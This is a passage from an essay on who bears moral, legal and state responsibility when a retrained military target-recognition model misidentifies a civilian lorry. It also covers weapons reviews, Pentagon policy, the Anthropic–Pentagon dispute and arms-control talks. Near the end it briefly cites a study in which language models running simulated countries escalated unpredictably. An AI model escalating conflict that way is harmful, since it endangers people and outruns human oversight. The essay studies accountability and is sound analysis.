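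The third premise describes online learning much better than it describes the 02:00 update, because the brigade's engineers had a finished version before anyone used it. They couldn't find the error by reading the parameters, but they could have tested the model on pictures of lorries carrying pipes. The premise fits the commander better than the engineers. Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them, and at 06:00 she had only two minutes and one label to go on.

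The first premise is the weaker one because it doesn't specify how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Matthias thought statistical knowledge was not enough, since knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. But people often deserve blame for risks whose victims they could not have predicted. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian will step into the road. If the officer who released the new version knew that it mislabels about one civilian lorry in a hundred, they knew what kind of mistake would happen and could have refused to release it. Matthias's argument shows that nobody could foresee the death of these five people, but not that nobody is responsible for it.

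Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that somebody must be able to answer for each death in a just war. Otherwise, in his view, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives can't learn who decided to kill and why. He concluded that using a type of weapon is wrong if it normally leaves nobody who can answer for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow considered an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they control its choices no more than parents control those of grown children. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less the commander who sent it resembles a gunner who accepts that some shells will stray. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions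 that their commanders do not fully control but are too immature to be held responsible for them. He concluded that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Unlike this aircraft, a classifier has no purposes. Sparrow himself thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, disputed the responsibility gap even for autonomous weapons. He later argued that such a weapon is either a genuine agent or a kind of social institution, which people run.

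Sparrow did raise one case that resembles the strike at 06:00. A fighter pilot decides to fire after looking at a display on which AI has already sorted the radar contacts into friends and enemies. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow doubted that this settles who is responsible if the display is wrong.

### What each person knew

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of this debate, points out that a gap can arise only in hard cases, where nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. It is not yet clear whether anybody was careless in the story of the 02:00 update.

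Suppose first that several people were responsible. Last week the brigade struck 60 lorries that the old version of the system had identified as launchers. Twelve were carrying pipes or drilling equipment, but the labeller saw only burnt metal and marked all 60 as launchers.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | That some of the wrecks were unrecognisable | Marked those images "unknown" |
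| Engineer | That the labels came from strike reports, and the test images from the same strikes | Tested the model on vehicles that patrols had inspected |
| Release authority | That the new version scored well, but not how weak the test was | Asked where the labels came from, or delayed the release |
| Analyst | The score of 91% and what the drone image showed, but not that the version was four hours old | Asked for a second sensor |
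| Commander | The recommendation and the analyst's endorsement | Waited, or ordered staff to tell her about every update |
| Vendor | That its models had confused pipes with rocket tubes for another customer | Warned the brigade, and made the screen announce a new version |
| State, through its officials | That units were retraining models on unverified strikes | Banned the practice, or paid for people to check the labels |

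Nobody had the whole picture, but at least four of the people involved had good reason to worry and did nothing, so this is not a responsibility gap. Philosophers call the difficulty of sorting out their shares the problem of many hands. Oimann argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, so the engineer's mistake does not reduce the release authority's responsibility. The labeller is perhaps the hardest to judge. If the labelling software had no "unknown" button, whoever designed it deserves more of the blame.

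Now suppose that everyone was careful. Patrols inspected the wrecks, so all the labels were right. The engineers tested both versions on the same 1,000 civilian lorries. The old version wrongly flagged 20 and the new one only 12, so the release authority approved the new one. It had stopped flagging 13 of the original 20 but had begun flagging five that the old version had correctly left alone, and the pipe lorry at 06:00 resembled those five.

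If there is a gap in responsibility anywhere, it is in this case, where the update was a good decision even though the old version would not have flagged the lorry.

### Three replies to the gap

One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable tool. Oimann cites the philosopher Sebastian Köhler, who compares AI to police dogs. A handler who trains a dog badly is responsible if it bites a bystander, but if the handler took every reasonable precaution, the bite is an accident. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly argue that if engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard and a once-in-a-century storm beyond that standard destroys it, there may be nobody to blame.

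This reply easily covers the careless brigade. If it also holds for the careful one, the five deaths were an accident. Matthias's conclusion then stands, but the moral problem is not new, because he himself had said that nobody is to blame when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Even so, somebody decided that 12 wrong flags per 1,000 lorries were acceptable, and that person should have to defend the number. The reply also works only if people know which tool they are choosing. The commander had accepted the risks of the old version. If nobody told her about the update, whoever installed it took that choice away from her.

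Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. The farm workers' families would then at least know who had accepted responsibility. The obvious objection is that agreeing to take the blame cannot make someone guilty of harm they could not have prevented, so the arrangement risks producing a scapegoat. It works better if the general who signs can also refuse updates and stop the system, because she then has a strong reason to ask where the labels came from.

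The third reply is that the gap is no wider than in other large organisations. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith, who argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor could have expected. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) likewise connects the debate to much older disputes about responsibility. A 2026 book chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and blames any gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. It warns that decision-makers will be tempted to treat a machine's output as "moral insulation".

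The comparison is fair but not reassuring, since armies have often failed to hold anyone responsible even when no AI was involved. Learning also changes how a mistake can be investigated. An officer who misidentified the lorry could at least try to explain why, while the classifier only produces a score. But investigators can run the same image through the classifier again, which they cannot do with an officer's judgement on a particular morning.

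All three replies are stronger when the system only recommends. Sparrow's claim that the machine's own choices break the link between people and deaths no longer applies, because the commander chose to destroy the lorry. Part of the gap remains because, although she controlled the strike, she did not know what she was striking and could not, in two minutes, check the system that had misinformed her. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, therefore questions whether having a human authorise a strike should count as the central safeguard.

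The reply about choosing a tool holds if the people who rely on the model know its version and error rates. Assigning responsibility in advance works if the person assigned it has real power over releases. The comparison with other organisations is a good reason not to treat AI as a unique moral catastrophe, but it doesn't help us decide who should be held responsible in the lorry case.

### Intent and recklessness

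Criminal liability is harder to establish than moral blame. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence, such as a death, or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

A commander who destroys a civilian lorry because she thinks it is a rocket launcher does not intend to attack civilians. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the issue in such a case is whether relying on the system's faulty output was a reasonable mistake of fact. At the International Criminal Court, even an unreasonable mistake can be a defence, because under Article 32 it need only remove the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Judges may still refuse to believe that a commander made an absurd mistake.

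Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Suppose the analyst had told the commander that the new version was four hours old and had mistaken two tractors for launchers that morning, and she had approved the strike without another look. She would have been reckless, though not certain that she was killing civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read Article 30 as excluding recklessness. Whether her approval was a war crime could therefore depend on which court tried her.

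If a commander approves 100 recommendations from a system that she knows is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 38,000. She therefore knows that she will almost certainly hit a wrong target eventually, even though she is 90% sure of each one. A prosecutor could argue that the wrongful deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Her lawyer would reply that the crime consists of directing a particular attack at civilians, and that she never knowingly did so. No international court appears to have settled the question.

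Even when a strike relies on a learned tool, it can still be clear what the commander knew. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Because the tool found the right man, the legal question is whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military gain, which the officers could consider without understanding the software.

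Most of the people in the table are in no danger of a war crimes trial. A labeller who deliberately marked farm lorries as launchers to get farmers killed would be guilty of a very serious crime, but one who guessed under pressure would not be a war criminal. National military law can deal with lesser faults. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

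### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

Commanders can also be guilty for failing to act. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* summarises the doctrine, which courts developed in trials after the Second World War. The accused must have had authority over subordinates, known or had reason to know that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes.

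Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Commanders must also ensure that their troops know their obligations, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not clear a superior who had information pointing to it and did not take all feasible measures. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" about their forces' crimes. The United States has joined neither treaty, but the ICRC considers the doctrine part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

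Command responsibility may not cover the strike at 06:00, even though the commander should have known that the classifier had changed. "Should have known" is a much easier standard to meet than intent, but the doctrine makes her answer for other people's crimes, and here there may be none. A classifier has no intent, so it cannot commit a war crime, and the analyst made an honest mistake. The duty to punish also makes no sense for software.

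Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to make sure that people train and test the systems properly, watch them in use and stop them when they go wrong. Any discipline would fall on the humans involved. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat operators, procurement officers and developers as commanders, since developers often decide which targets an officer sees.

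This would give commanders a strong reason to ask about updates, but it has serious legal problems. There is still no underlying crime unless judges pretend that a machine can commit one. The Rome Statute also forbids courts from extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and calling software a subordinate looks like such an extension. Treating developers as commanders would stretch the law further. According to the ICRC, informal authority can be enough, but the superior must have "effective control", which means the material ability to prevent and punish crimes. The vendor's engineer can change what the analyst sees but can't forbid a strike or discipline the analyst. Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and punishing people who knowingly rely on it in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This sensibly focuses on what people knew,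 but it also requires a crime for them to assist.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, suggests a presumption that would shift the burden of evidence to superiors. The brigade's commander has far better access to the update's history than any prosecutor, so asking her to produce it has some justification. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so states would probably have to amend the treaty or limit the presumption to disciplinary cases.

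The existing doctrine works when the subordinates are human. If analysts knowingly approved farm lorries as launchers to meet a daily quota, and their commander had reports of it and did nothing, she could be guilty even if a model had proposed the targets.

### State responsibility

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty. It commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and the conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they disobey orders. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and Additional Protocol I both make a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and require it to pay compensation where appropriate. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the statute's provisions on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states.

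State responsibility suits harm caused by several careless mistakes much better than criminal law does. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. A labeller's guess, an engineer's poor test and an unannounced installation may each be too minor to punish, but together they could put the state in breach of that duty. Blaming the vendor would not excuse the state, because the duty to verify belongs to the side that attacks.

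The careful brigade may not have put its state in breach. If its people did everything feasible, an honest mistake generally does not violate the law of war, although lawyers disagree about how reasonable the mistake has to be. The families might then have no claim under these rules, but the state could still choose to pay them. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The settlement ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice before the judges ruled on responsibility. Few such cases reach the court, because it can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Compensation also would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the decision to kill.

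### Records for an inquiry

Investigators could work out most of what happened at 06:00 if the brigade had kept the right records. They would need both versions of the model, the training images with the name of whoever labelled each one, the test results and the signature on the release. They would also need the drone video, an exact copy of what the analyst and the commander had on their screens, and a record of what they opened and for how long. Finally, they would need a list of every change to the threshold, the map and the software, with the time and the name of whoever made it.

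They could then show the lorry's image to both versions and confirm the scores of 62% and 91%. If they suspected the labels, they could remove the 12 wrong ones, retrain the model and see whether the lorry's score fell back below 80%. They would need to retrain it several times because training involves some chance. If the score fell, the labels probably caused the rise, but if it stayed near 91%, something else did. Oimann rightly objects that finding a cause does not settle who deserves blame. But nobody will think to question the labeller, or the person who left out the "unknown" button, without knowing that the labels were the cause.

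Storage is not much of an obstacle. Saving a one-megabyte screenshot for each of 1,000 daily approvals would take a gigabyte a day, and saving a new 200-megabyte model every night would take 73 gigabytes a year. Drone video takes up much more, about 1.8 gigabytes an hour for each feed, but an army could keep only the hours around each strike.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy's research office, recommends two kinds of log. One covers a system's history before use, including where its data and software came from and who worked on it, and the other records inputs, actions and outcomes during operations. The study aims to turn such requirements into contract terms that the military can test, which is more useful than another statement of principles. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano,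 2025) similarly proposes a continuous archive of what the system did, the sequence of decisions and what its operators entered. If the system keeps learning in use, the archive must also save regular copies of the model so that investigators can rerun earlier versions.

The most practical suggestions come from a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. It opens with an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's model, and no procedure for doing so. In one proposed drill, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each before approving. The warning would apply to any recently updated model. It would require extra documentation and a review afterwards, but would not stop the strike.

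With that drill, the brigade's commander would have heard at 06:00 that the model was new. She might still have approved the strike, but she could not have said that nobody had told her. This improves accountability, though it would be somewhat unfair to her if she still had only two minutes. Officers might also start acknowledging the warnings automatically, without considering them.

Records are of little use if the people under investigation control them. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants Congress to require three things after credible evidence of grave civilian harm: a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. The suspension is the most contentious part, because an enemy could fake evidence of a massacre to get a useful system switched off.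 The review doesn't carry that risk, but it depends on the unit having kept the version of the model it was using at the time. An army could guard against its loss by automatically sending a copy of every model and log to an inspector outside the chain of command.

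## What states must review, test and agree

Saved models and logs help investigators after a strike goes wrong. Many states also have a legal duty to examine a weapon before anyone uses it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

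Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret, and no international body checks the work. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, Ukraine, Russia and China, but there is evidence of regular reviews in only a minority of them. The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not joined. The Pentagon still reviews its weapons, but under its own rules, which it can change.

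Unlike a rifle, which is much the same ten years after its review, the brigade's classifier changed overnight. The drafters of 1977 did not settle how far a weapon can change before the state has to review it again, or whether a network that finds and ranks targets is a weapon, means or method at all.

### Whether a targeting network needs a review

Lawyers generally use "weapon" for the thing that does the damage, "means" for weapons and the equipment used to attack with them, and "method" for the way forces fight. On a narrow reading of these terms, Maven is staff equipment, like a map or a radio, and falls outside all three because it hurts nobody until a person orders a strike. This reading keeps legal review manageable, since armed forces buy thousands of programs and lawyers can't examine them all.

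On a broader reading, whether software needs review depends on what it contributes to an attack. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists Maven's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2021) that states should review such systems even though a person makes the final decision.

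The broader reading seems better, at least for software that names targets. Lawyers would certainly review a missile whose seeker recognises rocket launchers. The same recognition model does much the same job at a headquarters if a commander has two minutes to decide and little information except the model's label. The case for a review is weaker if analysts establish for themselves what each object is.

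A review of a recognition model also has to be more specific than a review of a poisonous gas, which is unlawful everywhere. The detector described earlier finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 500 launchers and 500 civilian lorries, it would make 450 correct flags and five wrong ones. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, more than half its flags would be wrong. Lawyers could reasonably approve it for the first place and not the second, so an approval means very little unless it names the place and the type of target.

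### When an update needs a fresh review

The strictest approach is to review every version. The Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) lists, among the weapons states should review, any that has passed a review "but that is subsequently modified". Taken literally, this covers every retrained model. Suppose a review takes one team ten working days and engineers produce a new version every night. The state would need about 14 teams for one model, and each version would be at least two weeks old when units received it. With reviews that long, Project Maven could not have gone through six versions in five days.

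States could instead review the limits within which a model may change. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical software. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes its intended changes and how it will test them, and then doesn't have to apply again for updates that stay within the plan. The Pentagon's autonomy directive uses a looser version of this approach.

Lawyers might approve the brigade's classifier only for rocket launchers, in two named valleys, as long as no version wrongly flags more than 2% of civilian lorries. The careful brigade's update would have passed, because it wrongly flagged 12 in 1,000, and the strike on the pipe lorry would still have happened. Lawyers could add that a new version may make no more than three mistakes on lorries that the old one got right. That would have blocked the update, which made five such mistakes, but the brigade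 would then have kept a version that wrongly flagged 20 in 1,000.

Engineers should also compare each version with the one the lawyers reviewed, not just last week's. If a rule allows each weekly update to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, the model can lose ten points in 20 weeks without breaking the rule. Testing also requires a lot of data. A model must make no mistakes on about 300 fresh images before engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

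The remaining option is to forbid changes to systems in the field. China has come closest to proposing this in UN talks. It wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it lists "evolution" as one of their features, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. But China would call a weapon unacceptable only if it were also lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate and impossible to stop. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly restrict China.

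The Red Cross goes further and has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that keeps adjusting its own parameters would have trouble meeting that standard.

A frozen model is easy to review, but it keeps its known faults and falls behind an enemy who adapts. Approved limits are probably the best of the three answers for central retraining. They are harder to apply to online learning, which has no finished version to test against them. A ban looks reasonable for software that proposes targets, but much less so for software that filters noise out of a sonar signal.

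### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under it, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right amount of judgment differs between, for example, a ship's defensive gun and a missile fired at a city.

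The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no general rule that humans must select all targets, although Defense One writes that Pentagon policy still requires this. The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins, and a similar group of three must agree again before units receive the weapon.

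Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

The testing rules apply more widely. Testers must check that weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", a demanding standard if they take it seriously. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Operators need clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and a clear way to switch its functions off.

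Testers must also confirm that AI systems "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive sensibly treats fast retraining as a safety feature, but the same speed lets a faulty version reach the field sooner.

Once a system is in service, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any change, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Additional tests focus on new or revised "operating states". This wording suits conventional software better than learned models. The brigade's classifier might have the same states before and after the update, such as searching, tracking and reporting, and still begin to mistake pipes for rocket tubes. Testers could catch that under the general duty to test changes, but only if they choose suitable images.

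A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. One night's retraining probably doesn't make a substantial difference, but two hundred nights' retraining might, and small changes should count together because the comparison is with the approved weapon. Somebody has to measure those changes, however, and the directive doesn't specify how large a difference must be to require a new review.

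The policy's biggest omission for an intelligent battlespace is that it covers only weapon systems. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a drone that films a lorry, even if the drone's classifier determines what the commander sees. Cyber capabilities are excluded too. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them.

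Whether the directive applies to Maven depends on how officials classify it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank them, which is a fair description of Maven. If officials treat Maven and the missiles it helps to aim as one weapon system, the testing rules apply, but the senior review does not, because a person selects each target. If they treat Maven as a separate information system, none of the directive applies.

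The 2023 revision mostly clarified the original 2012 policy. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the policy grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but added no major limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks. It also cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials read "substantially differ" strictly or loosely.

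### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it by issuing a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft also adds detail on human judgment, requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

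The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also makes the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds, responsible for checking these systems. Under Directive 3000.09, that office already decides which changes to a fielded weapon need further tests. With far fewer testers, it would have to check fewer updates or check each one less carefully.

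The House committee's draft deals more directly with decision support. Hudson notes that it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons, and recommendations to attack. That would cover Maven even if it is not considered a weapon. Both texts are committee drafts, and the final law may differ.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

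A company that makes a model can also restrict its use, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. Anthropic rejected it on 26 February, and within a week Hegseth had formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk.

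The Pentagon argues that a government answerable to voters should decide which lawful uses its forces need. It worried that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails or parameters, and that the model might refuse to work during an operation. Those doubts had grown when an Anthropic executive asked about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports the Pentagon's position, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of critical software keeping control of lawful military uses.

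Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also said it had no back door or remote kill switch in Claude. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed less in practice than their rhetoric suggested, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how Claude may be used.

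The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judge found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth made under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security.

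That law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority held that motives are irrelevant, so even an honest company can be a risk. The majority's answer on the kill switch is directly relevant to learning networks. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length).

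Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive, because the same law also lists "sabotage" and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

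On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

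For now, a supplier may set limits and the Pentagon may refuse to buy on those terms. The ruling also lets the Pentagon keep the supplier's product out of other contractors' military work, which makes insisting on a limit much more expensive for the supplier.

The majority's reasoning about updates applies to every supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rival language models are just as opaque, and their makers also retrain them. Excluding Anthropic does not remove the risk that a new version behaves unexpectedly during a strike. Testing each version before release would reduce that risk, whoever made the model.

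The limits that suppliers set are also a weak substitute for public rules. Each supplier's limits cover only its own product, and the supplier can give them up in its next negotiation.

### International rules and talks

International talks on autonomous weapons could produce a treaty, but they mostly leave out software that advises people. Newer, broader international efforts on military AI include such software, but none is binding.

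The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The declaration covers military AI in general, including tools that only make recommendations. States that endorse it agree to test these tools throughout their lives and to train people to recognise automation bias. They should also make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in "self-learning or continuously updating" systems, for instance by monitoring them. The declaration is one of the few international texts that mention learning after deployment, and its wording on this closely resembles that of Directive 3000.09.

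The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose texts have lost support as they have become more specific. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the final document, and that the United States and China did not.

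In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed one resolution on autonomous weapons and another on AI in the military domain. On the first, 166 states voted in favour, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The second affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. In response to that resolution, the Red Cross recommended that armed forces re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety, reliability or legality. This advice would apply to a network like Maven, unlike the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

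On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The UN secretary-general and the Red Cross had wanted a finished treaty by 2026.

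In the earlier talks, experts used a working description of autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. If the new text keeps a similar description, it will not cover a network that sends its list of targets to a human for approval, however little time that person has, but it might cover a network connected to missiles that fire by themselves.

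| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Does it reach a network that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binding on states that have joined | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Only if officials count the network as part of a weapon system |
| House committee's draft | None unless it becomes law | Yes |
| 2023 political declaration | None | Yes |
| REAIM documents | None | Yes |
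| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | None | No |
| UN resolution on military AI | None | Yes |
| Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable weapons | None, but meant for a treaty | No |
| Geneva talks | Undecided | Probably not |

States that want their legal reviews to cover decision support can do so without a new treaty. They could announce that they will treat software that identifies targets as a means of warfare and review it under Article 36.

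### When two networks react to each other

Everything so far concerns one state's network. In a crisis, two of them may watch each other. Suppose each side keeps ten aircraft in the air and adds some in proportion to the number its software counted on the other side an hour earlier:

A's aircraft = 10 + a × B's last count

B's aircraft = 10 + b × A's last count

If a and b are both 0.5, each side settles at 20 aircraft. At 0.8 they settle at 50, and at 0.9 at 100. At 1.1 they never settle, and each side has about 95 aircraft up after six hours, if it owns that many. The numbers settle only if a multiplied by b is less than 1. If one side's value is 0.8, they settle when the rival's is 1.2 but not when it is 1.3, so neither side can tell from its own software alone whether the combination is stable. Retraining can change a or b unintentionally, for example if a new model counts decoys as aircraft.

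Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used software to set prices for the same book about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price to more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Commanders watch more closely than the booksellers did, and people can stop the cycle by asking why the other side is reacting, but they have less chance to do so if they follow the software's recommendations within minutes.

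Unintended escalation is a plausible danger, but the evidence from military settings is too thin to show how large it is. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described a single war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run simulated countries and found that all five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, but those models are now badly out of date. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues for managing competition over military AI so that it does not lead to unintended conflict between states.

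### NATO's Maven

Allies, by contrast, may use the same network without being able to examine it. In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version called Maven Smart System NATO for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's operations. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after stating its requirement.

Thirty of NATO's 32 members, all except the United States and Türkiye, have joined Additional Protocol I. If the system is a means of warfare, each of the thirty must determine for itself whether using it is lawful, even if the United States has approved it or NATO has bought it. But a small ally may not have the staff to test the system, and the United States may classify the training data. As a practical compromise, a model's supplier could give every ally the version number, the error rates for each type of target and terrain, and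 notice before the model changes. Allies could then test the model on a few hundred images of their own, ideally ones the supplier has never seen.

Palantir's software includes a tool to speed up the release of intelligence to foreign partners, according to CSIS. Faster sharing would remove some of the delays that GAO found, but allies using the same classifier could mistake its repeated errors for independent confirmation.

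### Confidence-building measures

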